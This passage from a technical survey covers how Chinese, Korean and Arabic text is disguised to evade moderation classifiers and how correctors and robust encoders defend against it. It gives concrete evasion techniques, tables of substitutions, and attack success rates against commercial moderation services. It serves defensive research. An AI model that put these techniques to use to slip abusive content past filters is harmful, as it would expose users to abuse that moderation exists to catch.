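Li, Du and colleagues (2020), in *TextShield*, trained a corrector on deliberately disguised text instead of accidental mistakes. They treated the task as translation from disguised Chinese into normal Chinese, using an LSTM network that reads the whole text before writing a new one, so the output can differ in length from the input. In their example, the input sentence ends in 远离堵搏, where lookalikes replace two characters, and the network restores the ending to 远离赌博, "keep away from gambling".

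The data for each of two tasks, detecting abusive comments and detecting pornographic ones, included 10,000 offending and 10,000 normal comments from Chinese social media, averaging about 40 characters. For each task, a program then made two million pairs of original and altered sentences, half from these comments and half from film reviews. It altered the text in six ways: inserting symbols, splitting characters, and replacing characters with pinyin, traditional forms, look-alikes or homophones.

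The restored text goes to a small CNN or LSTM classifier that combines vectors for meaning, shape and sound, much like the encoders in the previous section. These vectors may still help the classifier recognize a disguised word that the translator missed. The table shows results in percent for the CNN on abusive comments. The middle column covers comments that users had disguised themselves, with at most one altered word. The last column covers attacks by a version of TextBugger that queried the whole system, including the defense, and could change up to four words per text.

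| Defense | Accuracy, ordinary comments | Accuracy, users' disguises | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| Pycorrector (open-source corrector) | 84 | 49.1 | 83.0 |
| Baidu's corrector | 85 | 49.8 | 78.6 |
| Sound and shape vectors | 87 | 71.4 | 62.2 |
| Translator | 87 | 85.7 | 37.5 |
| Translator and vectors | 88 | 92.2 | 21.9 |

The translator helped more than the vectors, and using both worked best. On pornographic comments, the full defense cut the attack's success rate from 83.9% to 23.6%. No version of the full system lowered accuracy on ordinary text by more than two percentage points. In the abuse task, both spelling correctors lowered accuracy on ordinary comments by more than two points, partly because they treated abusive words as misspellings and replaced them.

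When Li and colleagues sent the defended CNN texts that had fooled the undefended one, only 8.8% succeeded. The success rate rose to 21.9% when the attack could query the defended system. The defense still worked far better than the spelling corrector in the 2021 study of spam and film comments, which barely reduced the success of a search-based attack.

However, the attack used the same six kinds of change as the translator's training pairs. The team also made dozens of altered copies of each original comment, and the paper doesn't say whether they kept the classifier's test comments out of the translator's training data. If they didn't, the translator could have partly memorized the answers.

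Comments that users disguised are a better test of the translator than generated ones. Li and colleagues measured the error rate as the number of edits separating each text from its original, relative to its length. On generated disguises, the translator cut this rate by 74% for abusive comments, from 0.198 to 0.051. It did less well on users' disguises, cutting the rate by 58% for abusive comments and 42% for pornographic ones. All these comments were offensive, so the results don't show how often the system misjudges harmless comments with odd spelling.

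The translator repaired more than 60% of the symbols users inserted, but fewer than 20% of the homophones in abusive comments and fewer than 30% in pornographic ones. Homophones are less conspicuous than symbols inside a word because they are ordinary characters, so the translator can easily copy them. The classifier often recognized the comments anyway because it had the pinyin vectors and sometimes needed only one restored word.

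In 2020, Li and colleagues also attacked the moderation services of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Netease. The attack succeeded between 81% and 94% of the time, usually after changing fewer than two words. But TextShield had been trained on comments from the same collection and on the same kinds of changes that the attack used, so comparing it with these services doesn't show how it would have handled a kind of change that was new to all of them.

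### Learning from the corrector's own errors

LIMIT, the generator by Feng and colleagues, tries to prepare a corrector for errors outside its training pairs. The team altered 300,000 texts from Chinese Wikipedia and trained a model to restore them. During training, the model also produces twelve likely corrections for each altered sentence, many of them wrong. The program ranks them by their closeness to the original and applies a penalty for each pair of a better and a worse correction. In its usual form, the penalty is

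max(0, *γ* + *s*(worse) − *s*(better)),

where *s* is the similarity that the model assigns between a correction and the altered sentence, and *γ* is a small margin. The penalty disappears once the better correction scores higher by at least *γ*. When LIMIT writes its final correction, it also adds a bonus for similarity to the input, to discourage unnecessary changes.

On a test that mixed pinyin, splits and ordinary wrong characters, F1 rose from 75.2 with plain fine-tuning to 75.6 with the ranking penalty and 81.2 with the similarity bonus. The bonus brought nearly all of the gain, but the penalty helped more when the corrected text went to a summarization program.

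LIMIT protected classifiers only slightly. Altered spelling lowered BERT's accuracy on offensive comments from 93.1% to 80.5%, and LIMIT raised it to 82.4%, recovering about a seventh of the loss. On four other tasks, LIMIT raised accuracy by 0 to 3.5 points. The largest of these gains, on app descriptions, brought accuracy to 59.7%, above the 58.4% on the unaltered originals, so some of it is probably due to chance. The tests used random changes rather than changes chosen to exploit weaknesses in LIMIT.

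### Restoration by language models

The homophone-graph method from *Breaking the Cloak!*, described in the section on Weibo, uses a language model only to score possible replacements. If 理解 (lǐjiě, "understand") were on its list, the method would change 李姐 to 理解 only where that made the sentence more probable. It would change 我不李姐 to 我不理解 ("I don't understand"), which is much more probable, but would leave 李姐来了 ("Miss Li is here") unchanged because 理解来了 ("understanding is here") is less probable. If several strings match, the method first makes the replacement that raises the probability most and then recalculates, because each restored word makes the context clearer for the next.

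This approach restored every disguised word, and changed nothing else, in 81% of ToxiCloakCN's comments. GPT-4o did so in 25% when prompted to restore the text. The method also worked on look-alike characters when it used a graph of visually similar characters. It can't restore split characters or emoji, or find insults that aren't on the list.

A language model can also propose the original word itself. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, collected 365 homophones from Weibo and the forum Tieba, such as 蕉绿 ("banana green") for 焦虑 (both jiāolǜ, "anxiety"). They asked four models for the original words without context. They then replaced one or more characters with others that sound the same or similar, to make variants the models had probably never seen, such as 浇律.

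| Model | Known homophones | New variants |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.6% | 6.5% |
| o3-mini | 62.2% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.3% | 51.4% |

The stronger models can restore many new variants, so they aren't relying only on memory. The drop doesn't measure memory exactly, though, because some variants also change the tones, and a nonsense word without context can have several reasonable originals. Context sentences improved the results, while adding pinyin helped little. *Phun-Bench* (2026) reduces the ambiguity by using 1,098 common four-character idioms, since four syllables in a fixed order usually match only one idiom. A program replaces the idioms' characters with common homophones, producing meaningless strings that are unlikely to appear in any training data.

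For *RiskChainBench*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on whole messages with several disguises at once. The messages direct readers to a website, and the team invented all of them, with addresses that can't lead to a real site. A program made six disguised versions of each of 600 messages, using homophones, look-alikes, split characters, emoji codes and altered addresses. The models had to return the original message, its purpose and the address. These are the results for five of the ten models:

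| Model | Address correct | Everything correct | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 66.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 73.3% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.9% | 65.7% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.6% | 65.6% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.2% | 16.1% | 20.2% |

The best models restored almost every character, a large improvement over the correctors of 2020 to 2024. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3 had nearly the same character error rate but differed by more than ten points on the address, where a single wrong character sends an investigator to the wrong site. Average accuracy can therefore hide the errors that matter most. "Everything correct" is a strict measure because it requires an exact copy of the original message. Every message in the test was disguised, so the results don't show how often these models would alter an undisguised message.

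### Overcorrection

A corrector that changes correct text can replace an abusive word with a harmless one, as the two spelling correctors did in the TextShield tests, or turn an innocent word into a banned one. LIMIT made between 24 and 43 unnecessary corrections in each of four test sets of 1,000 sentences, compared with 107 to 151 for plain fine-tuning. In the tests with classifiers, BERT's accuracy on unaltered text was exactly the same with and without LIMIT on all five tasks. This suggests that the team didn't run unaltered text through the corrector, although a platform would have to.

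The homophone-graph method can mistakenly add abusive words to a comment because it takes every replacement from a list of abusive terms. Even after the language model's check, it wrongly changed about 0.18% of the undisguised characters in ToxiCloakCN. At that rate, a 40-character comment would contain an average of 0.07 wrongly changed characters, so between 4% and 7% of such comments would gain an abusive word, depending on whether each error changes two characters or one. The same calculation gives less than 1% for the method's other test set, made from COLD.

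If 1,000 of 100,000 comments are disguised, the method would put abusive words into roughly 400 to 800 innocent comments at the lower rate and several thousand at the higher rate. The rate for ordinary comments is probably closer to the lower one, because ToxiCloakCN contains so many artificial homophones. Even so, there could be almost as many false positives as disguised comments.

Correction is especially likely to damage names, slang and dialect because they are improbable in standard text. People write 鸭梨 (yālí, a kind of pear) as a joke for 压力 (yālì, "pressure"), but someone selling fruit means the pear. In READIN, speech software turned 浸信 (jìnxìn, "Baptist") in the name of a Detroit church into 情形 (qíngxíng, "situation") because of the speaker's accent. The homophone graph allows for accents, which helps it find more disguised words but also creates more false matches.

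A platform can limit the damage from wrong corrections by using the restored text only for classification and publishing what the user wrote. It can also classify both versions and send a comment to a human moderator when the labels differ. The classifier can then still catch an abusive word that the corrector erased, and a wrong correction alone can't get an innocent comment removed. This requires a second classification for every changed comment and moderators' time for each disagreement.

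## Korean: letters inside the syllable block

An attacker can change one letter inside a Korean syllable block and get another valid block. For example, removing the final consonant from the first block of 감기 (gamgi, "a cold") gives 가기 (gagi, "going"). Argot had to discard nearly all the Chinese characters it assembled from components, because no such characters exist. Korean doesn't have this limit, because every block that modern letters can form has its own code point.

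### One formula for every block

The Unicode Consortium arranged the blocks so that a program can calculate a code point from the letters:

code = AC00 + (initial × 21 + vowel) × 28 + final.

AC00 is a hexadecimal number, equal to 44,032. The 19 initial consonants have the numbers 0 to 18, and the 21 vowels 0 to 20. The 27 final consonants have the numbers 1 to 27, and 0 means that the block has no final. In 감, the initial ㄱ is 0, the vowel ㅏ is 0 and the final ㅁ is 16, so the code point is

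44,032 + (0 × 21 + 0) × 28 + 16 = 44,048, or U+AC10.

Without the final consonant, the last number is 0 and the result is U+AC00, 가. For 한 (han), the numbers are 18, 0 and 4, which gives 44,032 + (18 × 21 + 0) × 28 + 4 = 54,620, or U+D55C. To recover the letters, a program subtracts 44,032, divides by 28 and then by 21, and keeps both remainders and the last quotient.

Changing, adding or removing one letter can turn a block into any of 65 others: 18 with a different initial, 20 with a different vowel and 27 with a different final or none. Simple arithmetic relates their code points, but a tokenizer with whole blocks in its vocabulary gives them unrelated numbers. The model then has to learn from text that 감 and 가 share two letters.

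### Which loose letters normalization can rejoin

Writers can also leave letters outside a block. The Unicode Consortium's FAQ *Korean* distinguishes two main sets of such letters. Conjoining jamo have separate code points for the same consonant at the start and end of a block. Compatibility jamo, which Unicode includes to support older encodings, have one code point per consonant for both positions. Typing a loose letter on a Korean keyboard normally produces a compatibility jamo.

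The usual form of normalization, NFC, rejoins only conjoining jamo. A broader form, NFKC, first replaces compatibility characters with their ordinary equivalents. It can join ㄱ to ㅏ, but it treats a separate ㅁ as an initial consonant and so can't put it back at the end of the block.

| Letters of 감 stored as | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| Conjoining jamo (U+1100, U+1161, U+11B7) | 감 | 감 |
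| Compatibility jamo (U+3131, U+314F, U+3141) | ㄱㅏㅁ | 가ㅁ |

UnicodeFYI's *Hangul Jamo* states that compatibility jamo cannot be combined by algorithm, which is true under NFC but only partly true under NFKC. Even conjoining jamo do not combine if a symbol separates them.

A platform could rejoin more letters by using the same rule as Korean typing software: a consonant after a vowel closes the block unless another vowel follows. That would turn ㄱㅏㅁ나무 back into 감나무 (gamnamu, "persimmon tree"). It wouldn't help if the writer had dropped or reordered letters, and it would have to leave alone loose letters that are in ordinary use, such as ㅋㅋ, which stands for laughter.

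### Breaking up the blocks

*Don't be a Fool* (Yu, Choi and Kim, 2024) tests eight changes found in offensive Korean posts. Three insert something into a word, three copy a letter to a neighboring position, and two take syllable blocks apart.

| Change | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Insert ㅋ | 감나무 | 감낰ㅋㅋ무 |
| Insert a space | 감나무 | 감 나무 |
| Insert a symbol | 감나무 | 감@나무 |
| Copy an initial to the previous block | 감나무 | 감남무 |
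| Copy a vowel into a new block | 감나무 | 감나아무 |
| Carry a final over to the next block | 감이 | 가미 |
| Split off a final | 감나무 | 가ㅁ나무 |
| Split a whole block | 감나무 | ㄱㅏㅁ나무 |

감이 ("persimmon" as the subject of a sentence) and 가미 sound the same because Koreans pronounce a final consonant at the start of the next syllable if that syllable begins with a vowel. Splitting a whole block can do more damage. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, splitting just one block of a word caused a BERT tokenizer to replace the entire word with the unknown token.

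The classifiers were trained on unaltered comments from two collections, KoLD and K-HATERS, and tested on comments with 30%, 60% or 90% of the words altered. A program chose the words and changes at random, without querying the classifier to search for changes that would fool it. With 60% of the words altered, BERT's macro F1 fell from 78.6 to about 70 when the program used only insertions or only copied letters, and to 65.7 when it only split blocks. Splitting did the most damage, but insertions, which work in any script, also lowered the score considerably.

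### Adding the first layer to the last

BERT processes text in twelve layers. A classifier normally uses only the last layer's vector for a special marker at the start of the text, which represents the whole text. Yu and colleagues suspected that this vector loses useful information about the individual tokens, and that earlier layers still contain it. In their simplest defense, the classifier uses

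*v* = *h*₁ + *h*₁₂,

where *h*₁ and *h*₁₂ are the marker's vectors from the first and last layers. This adds nothing to train. Another version, max pooling, takes the largest value in each position across all the layers. The table shows macro F1 for two BERT models, one pretrained on clean text and the other on online comments.

| Model | Unaltered | 30% altered | 60% altered | 90% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
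| Clean text | 78.6 | 75.2 | 68.0 | 62.4 |
| Clean text, first and last layers | 79.2 | 77.0 | 71.2 | 65.5 |
| Comments | 79.6 | 77.2 | 71.3 | 67.0 |
| Comments, max pooling | 80.2 | 77.6 | 73.6 | 71.1 |

Adding the first layer recovered about three points at the higher rates, roughly as much as pretraining on comments did. That is a good gain for a single layer, but the model still lost almost 14 points when 90% of the words had changed.

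The reason for the gain is less certain. If the outer layers hold the useful information, giving more weight to the layers near both ends should also help. When Yu and colleagues tried this, scores on altered text were slightly lower than with no pooling. They concluded that only the first and last layers help and that some of the layers between them do harm. With DeBERTaV3, a newer encoder, adding the first layer raised the average score on altered text only from 70.6 to 70.8. The best method also differed between the two BERT models, so a platform would have to test the options on its own classifier.

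### Replacing letters by sound

Taking blocks apart leaves visible traces. PHISH, the attack that Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PHISH in MESH*, designed, replaces one or two letters in a block with similar-sounding ones and reassembles the block, so the result contains only ordinary Korean characters. A table lists the permitted replacements:

- Initials can change within a group such as ㄱ, ㄲ and ㅋ, which a speaker forms in the same part of the mouth. This turns 감 (gam) into 캄 (kam).
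- Vowels can gain or lose a short *w* or *y* sound, as when ㅏ (a) becomes ㅑ (ya).
- Finals can change to others with the same standard pronunciation. 낫 ("sickle"), 낮 ("daytime") and 낯 ("face") are all pronounced *nat*.

The blocks in the last group sound the same on their own, but their pronunciations differ before a vowel. 낮에 ("in the daytime") is pronounced *naje*, while 낫에 would be *nase*. PHISH doesn't check the next block, so some of its replacements change the sound more than intended.

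Kim and colleagues also proposed a defense, MESH, which gives a BERT-type classifier the text's pronunciation. A program first converts the text to a sequence of sounds. Each position in the text then collects information from those sounds through cross-attention. In its standard form, the result for text position *i* is

*o*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ,

where *v*ⱼ is a vector for sound *j*, and the weight *a*ᵢⱼ is larger the better that sound matches what position *i* is looking for. The weights for each position add up to 1. Sequential MESH adds this step after the model's usual self-attention, in which text positions exchange information with each other. Direct MESH replaces self-attention with it.

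All the classifiers were trained on unaltered comments, and every test was run ten times. Changing one letter in 10% of the blocks that PHISH can alter lowered the ordinary classifiers' F1 by at most 1.5 points. The table shows a much stronger attack on KoLD comments, which changed two letters in 30% of the alterable blocks. Each cell gives F1 before and after the attack.

| Model | No defense | Direct MESH | Sequential MESH |
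|---|---|---|---|
| KLUE-BERT | 75.1 → 56.6 | 75.9 → 68.9 | 79.5 → 70.9 |
| KLUE-RoBERTa | 72.6 → 41.6 | 75.9 → 69.6 | 75.9 → 69.3 |
| KCBERT | 77.5 → 69.2 | 77.7 → 72.4 | 81.4 → 72.7 |

Of the models tested without a defense, KCBERT, whose training text included news comments, was the most robust. Its vocabulary may be part of the reason. Changing one letter in 30% of the blocks in K-HATERS comments raised the share of unknown tokens to 17.9% for KLUE-BERT but only 4.7% for KCBERT. Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, since KLUE-RoBERTa had the same rate of unknown tokens as KLUE-BERT but lost far more accuracy.

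MESH helped the two KLUE models a great deal. For KCBERT, the sequential version mainly raised the score on unaltered comments. The attack then lowered its score by 8.7 points, slightly more than the 8.3-point drop for the undefended model. Kim and colleagues interpret the higher scores on unaltered comments as a sign that real users already replace letters by sound. That may be true, but sequential MESH also adds a layer to every block of the network, which could improve accuracy by itself. Direct MESH, which replaces a layer instead, raised the scores of KLUE-BERT and KCBERT on unaltered comments by less than one point.

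The study assumes that Koreans can read the altered comments, but didn't test this with readers. The assumption is reasonable when only a few letters are changed, but less so when two letters are changed in nearly a third of the blocks.

### KOTOX: rules from real reviews

For *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected disguised Korean from sites such as Agoda, Google Maps and Booking.com. One of their examples comes from a phrase meaning "only Koreans can recognize", which suggests some guests were hiding their reviews from hosts who use translation software. Experts in Korean linguistics sorted the disguises into 17 rules in five classes.

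| Class | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 한국인 여러분 ("dear Koreans") | 헌쿡인 열어분 |
| Shape | 야구 (yagu, "baseball") | OF구 |
| Other scripts and languages | 수상해 (susanghae, "suspicious") | 水상해 |
| Order and spacing | 외국여행 ("a trip abroad") | 외여국행 |
| Added symbols | 좋은 방 ("a nice room") | 좋은 ♡방♡ |

In the second row, the Latin letters O and F resemble the two jamo of 야. A writer can't put a Latin letter inside a block, but can take the block apart first or replace it with a similar-looking one, as Koreans do when they write 댕댕이 for 멍멍이 ("doggy"). Kim and colleagues had written that visual substitution is impossible in Korean because Unicode doesn't support it within a block, but neither of these methods needs that support. In the third row, 水 is the Chinese character for "water", which Koreans read as *su*.

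Lee and colleagues built the KOTOX dataset from pairs of neutral and toxic sentences in an earlier collection, in which a language model had written the toxic ones. They checked 7,555 pairs by hand and kept 2,294. A program then made three disguised versions of each pair, using two, three and four rules respectively. It applied most rules mechanically, but used the small language model GPT-5 nano for Latin spellings and for words translated into English or Japanese.

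They trained three classifiers on either the original or the disguised sentences. Each cell in the table gives F1 on original text, then on disguised text.

| Model | Trained on original text | Trained on disguised text |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 76.7 / 65.9 | 77.2 / 71.7 |
| RoBERTa | 91.9 / 70.0 | 92.0 / 85.0 |
| XLM-R | 95.1 / 53.7 | 96.3 / 89.6 |

XLM-R, a multilingual model, scored highest of the three on unaltered text but lowest on disguised text until it was trained on disguised examples. The paper describes its F1 as the score for toxic sentences, but the numbers look like averages over both classes. Before any training on these sentences, RoBERTa scored 33.3, exactly what a model would average by giving every sentence the same label. If the scores are averages, random guessing would get about 50, and XLM-R's 53.7 was hardly better.

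Training on disguised text recovered most of the lost performance and didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary text. But the training and test sentences used the same 17 rules, so XLM-R's score of 89.6 measures how well it learned those rules, not how well it would handle a new one. The same sentences probably didn't appear in both sets. The training, validation and test sets contain 5,505, 687 and 690 pairs, all multiples of three, which suggests that the three versions of each pair stayed in the same set.

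Lee and colleagues did test their training on 144 real disguised reviews, but only for restoring the original text. They scored the restorations with chrF, which compares short character sequences in two texts on a scale from 0 to 100. Fine-tuning on KOTOX raised Qwen2.5's score on the real reviews from 11 to 22 and that of Bllossom, a Korean model, from 16 to 31. On KOTOX itself, their scores rose from 15 to 36 and from 14 to 40. Some of the improvement therefore carried over to real disguises, but the restored reviews were still poor.

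Three native speakers restored 500 disguised sentences from KOTOX much better than the models did. Their average chrF was 82, compared with 53 for GPT-4.1 with five examples in its prompt and 36 for the fine-tuned Qwen2.5. Unlike the volunteers in the Argot study, these readers had to work out the original text themselves, so their scores are good evidence that the meaning survived. When the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 failed, it usually wrote fluent Korean with invented content, and disguised characters remained in only 1% of its outputs, so a moderator who saw only the restored sentence might not notice the error.

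The difficulty of a disguise depended on the task. HateBERT misclassified 36% of the sentences with added symbols and 27% of those with changes in sound, yet added symbols were the easiest disguise for Qwen2.5 to remove. The HateBERT comparison is rough, because every sentence combined at least two rules and HateBERT is an English model.

### Random typos in exam questions

Letters can also go wrong by accident. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, added random typing errors to 35,030 multiple-choice questions from Korean exams. They left the answer options unaltered. Four of the five error types affect letters:

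- replacing a letter with one from a neighboring key;
- dropping a final consonant, as in 감 → 가;
- repeating a letter outside its block;
- swapping letters, which breaks up the block.

The fifth removes spaces. Each type affected between 5% and 25% of the syllables, or of the spaces in the case of the fifth. The table shows the percent accuracy averaged over those rates.

| Model | Unaltered | Replaced | Dropped | Repeated | Swapped | No spaces |
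|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 2.4B | 41.9 | 39.1 | 38.9 | 40.6 | 38.4 | 41.7 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 47.2 | 43.7 | 43.3 | 45.3 | 41.4 | 46.9 |
| A.X 3.1 Light | 49.5 | 46.2 | 45.6 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.5 | 46.8 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 46.4 | 50.4 |

At the highest rate, the bigger EXAONE model had the largest loss, 10 percentage points. In three of the four models, dropping a final consonant did about as much damage as swapping letters, even though it leaves only valid blocks. Repeating a letter did less damage, presumably because all the original letters remain.

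The bigger EXAONE model lost more points than the smaller one, but it also started further above the 25% expected from guessing, by 22.2 points compared with 16.9. Replacing letters removed about a sixth of that margin for each model. Swapping letters removed 26% of it for the bigger model and 21% for the smaller one. The bigger model was therefore no more robust in this comparison, though two models are a small sample. Two much larger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, also lost more accuracy from letter errors than from missing spaces.

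Missing spaces lowered accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. Lee and Lee suggest that the tokenizers recover most of the word boundaries. In KOTOX, changes in order and spacing caused many classification errors, so the shuffled syllables were probably responsible for most of those errors.

To check that their errors were realistic, Lee and Lee compared them with 729,755 real mistakes from Korean typing and speech input. The five error types covered 96% of these. But the errors in the test were random, so the losses are weak evidence of how well the models would withstand a deliberate attack.

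### Why grammar correction failed

Lee and Lee also tried first correcting the questions with KoGEC, a program trained to fix Korean grammar, spacing and spelling. It repaired some loose letters but often left dropped finals uncorrected, since the resulting blocks are valid. When a question contained many errors, it sometimes wrote a fluent sentence with a different meaning. In one case, it removed the word "accounting" from a question about accounting information.

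Correction lowered all four models' accuracy on questions with replaced letters by 0.5 to 1.2 points. Warning the models about possible typos changed their accuracy by about one point at most and made Qwen3 worse on every type of error.

### When to reason step by step

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering worked better. It raised accuracy on every type of error in all four models, by 1.1 to 7.3 points, but it also raised accuracy on unaltered questions, usually by more. For A.X, the accuracy gap between unaltered questions and those with replaced letters grew from 3.3 to 4.6 points. Step-by-step reasoning clearly narrowed the gap between unaltered questions and those with typos only for the bigger EXAONE model.

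It also takes far more computation, with answers of up to 1,024 tokens instead of 8. Lee and Lee therefore proposed TACoT, which uses it only for questions that seem to contain typos:

1. The model reads the question, and the program takes the vector *h* for the last token from one of the middle or earlier layers. For each model, Lee and Lee had chosen the layer where questions with and without typos differ most, relative to the variation within each group.
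2. A probe, which is a small classifier, estimates the probability of a typo as *P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))). The weights *w* and *b* come from training on a separate set of 176 questions and altered versions of them.
3. If *P* reaches a threshold, the model reasons step by step. Otherwise it answers directly.

Lee and Lee tested the probe on the exam questions with one type of letter error left out of its training. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random question with typos above a random one without. Guessing would score 0.5. The four models' averages ranged from 0.91 to 0.94. Swapped letters were the easiest to detect (0.97 to 0.99) and dropped final consonants the hardest (0.84 to 0.92). When only 5% of the syllables had changed, the averages ranged from 0.79 to 0.85.

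This is a stricter test than KOTOX because the probe had never seen the type of error. But the probe's clean examples were all well-written questions, so it may also react to slang, dialect or unusual names. An attacker could look for changes the probe misses.

With the larger EXAONE model, TACoT raised accuracy on questions with replaced letters from 43.7% to 46.3%, close to the 46.9% for step-by-step reasoning on every question. Across the four models, it produced about 37% fewer output tokens than reasoning on every question. On unaltered questions, it lost nearly all of the accuracy gain from reasoning on every question, and the larger EXAONE model stayed at 47.2% instead of reaching 49.7%.

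Some of TACoT's gain comes from reasoning more often. On 7,311 questions that all four models could answer without typos, Lee and Lee compared it with a program that randomly chose the same number of questions for step-by-step reasoning. Compared with random choice, the probe's choices made almost no difference at the lowest error rate and added 0.8 to 2.3 points at the highest. The method also needs access to the model's internal vectors, so a company that uses a model through an online service normally can't apply it.

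### Building characters from their letters

*KOMBO* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024; not the team behind PHISH) takes a different approach, a BERT-size encoder that is given the letters from the start. It splits every block into three units, with an empty marker if there is no final consonant, so 감 is ㄱ, ㅏ, ㅁ and 가 is ㄱ, ㅏ, empty. The vocabulary needs only 170 entries, compared with 32,000 for a typical Korean BERT.

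Small network layers first adjust each letter's vector based on the neighboring letters. KOMBO then adds the vectors for the initial and the vowel, and a further layer combines the sum with the final's vector to make one vector for the block. This follows the way Koreans write a block, with the final below the other letters. The rest of the model works on these block vectors, like an ordinary BERT with one token per block. During pretraining, KOMBO predicts all three letters of a hidden block, so it can't use two of them to predict the third.

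Dropping the final letter of a three-letter block leaves the other two in place, and so does replacing any one letter. Kim and colleagues tested several kinds of typo on KorNLI, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared KOMBO with BERT models that use other units, including one whose tokens are based on meaningful parts of words. The table shows accuracy in percent at a typo rate of 40%.

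| Model | No typos | Inserted | Replaced | Dropped | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, parts of words | 73.8 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 54.9 | 54.4 |
| BERT, whole blocks | 72.6 | 66.9 | 64.6 | 54.7 | 54.8 |
| KOMBO | 73.8 | 67.7 | 68.1 | 54.9 | 54.5 |

KOMBO did clearly better with replaced letters but no better with dropped or swapped ones, possibly because the typos could affect any letter. Without its initial consonant or vowel, a block breaks into separate letters that no longer fit KOMBO's three positions. On a sentence-similarity task with 20% of the letters swapped, KOMBO scored 52.3, below the subword model's 57.2.

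Kim and colleagues also tested KOMBO on three collections of offensive comments. The task in BEEP! is to detect whether a comment is offensive, in K-MHaS to classify the type of abuse, and in KoLD to identify which of 22 groups a comment targets. The scores are F1 scores.

| Model | BEEP! | K-MHaS | KoLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, letters | 77.4 | 75.1 | 42.0 |
| BERT, whole blocks | 79.4 | 76.5 | 49.1 |
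| BERT, parts of words | 79.9 | 76.6 | 48.9 |
| KOMBO | 81.6 | 77.5 | 50.4 |

KOMBO beat the next best model by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Kim and colleagues used the comments as written, without adding disguised spellings, so the improvement may have little to do with evasion. Splitting the blocks into letters helped only when the model also recombined them, as the BERT model that received the same letters without merging them into blocks came last on all three collections.

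## Arabic: vowel marks, stretched letters and dots

In Arabic, writers can add vowel marks, stretch the line between two letters or choose between forms of some letters, and readers still recognize the word. A program can undo these changes with a few simple rules. Changed dots are harder to undo because they turn one ordinary letter into another.

### Four changes to one word

The word كتاب (kitāb, "book") has four letters: *k*, *t*, *ā* and *b*.

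| Change | Written | Code points | After simple normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | كتاب | 0643 062A 0627 0628 | كتاب |
| Vowel marks added | كِتَاب | 0643 **0650** 062A **064E** 0627 0628 | كتاب |
| Tatweel inserted | كتـاب | 0643 062A **0640** 0627 0628 | كتاب |
| Another form of alef | كتأب | 0643 062A **0623** 0628 | كتاب |
| Dots changed | كناب | 0643 **0646** 0627 0628 | كناب |
| Dots missing | كٮاٮ | 0643 **066E** 0627 **066E** | كٮاٮ |

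*Arabic Diacritics in the Wild* (Elgamal, Obeid and colleagues, 2024) lists nine diacritics in common use and reports that 1% to 2% of words in ordinary text for adults carry at least one. Tatweel makes a word longer without changing its meaning (Khairallah and Zubiaga, 2025, *ALHD*).

Simple Arabic normalization deletes the marks and tatweel. It also merges letter forms, so أ, إ and آ become plain alef (ا), ى becomes ي, and final ة becomes ه. Unicode normalization does none of this, so a program needs separate rules for Arabic. When a letter carries two marks, such as a vowel and the sign for a doubled consonant, Unicode normalization does put them in a fixed order. They look the same on screen in either order.

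These rules lose some information. Depending on its vowels, من can mean "from" (*min*), "who" (*man*) or "he granted" (*manna*). Elgamal and colleagues assume that writers who add a mark usually do so to prevent a misreading, so a program that strips marks discards those hints. The loss is small in news text but larger in poetry, scripture and children's books, where marks are common. Merging letter forms can also make different words identical, as when كتابة ("writing") becomes كتابه ("his book").

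The rules can't repair كناب. The letters ت and ن differ only in their dots in the middle of a word, but both are common, so merging them would confuse many ordinary words.

### Why preprocessing decides the result

Deleting vowel marks and tatweel protects a classifier completely against attacks that only add them, just as SubChar's NoIndex version does against exact Chinese homophones. Adding marks or tatweel can defeat a similar classifier that doesn't delete them.

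Alshahrani and Alshahrani produced incidental evidence of this in *Aladdin Genies*, where they used normalization itself as an attack. They applied one rule at a time to ordinary texts and checked whether the label changed. They attacked six published classifiers, three for identifying dialects and three for sentiment, all based on the Arabic models MARBERT or CAMeLBERT. They used 250 texts from each dataset. The table shows success rates in percent.

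| Classifier | ة → ه | Alef forms merged | Marks removed | All rules, with punctuation removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect, MARBERT | 47.6 | 0 | 0 | 52.0 |
| Dialect, CAMeLBERT Mix | 64.8 | 60.8 | 30.0 | 85.2 |
| Dialect, CAMeLBERT MSA | 42.8 | 28.0 | 29.6 | 60.4 |
| Sentiment, MARBERT | 6.4 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Sentiment, CAMeLBERT Dialectal | 6.0 | 7.6 | 10.8 | 18.8 |
| Sentiment, CAMeLBERT Mix | 6.0 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 14.8 |

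The four zeros are probably due to MARBERT's tokenizer. Many BERT tokenizers break accented letters into a plain letter and a mark, then delete the mark. In Unicode, أ, إ and آ break up this way but ة doesn't. A tokenizer that does this would give the model the same input before and after the first two kinds of change, but not after the change to ة, which matches the pattern in the table.

A platform that defended the CAMeLBERT sentiment classifiers by applying all these normalization rules to their input would change the label of roughly one text in six, even with no attack. To avoid this, it would have to train the classifiers on normalized text as well.

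### Look-alike letters

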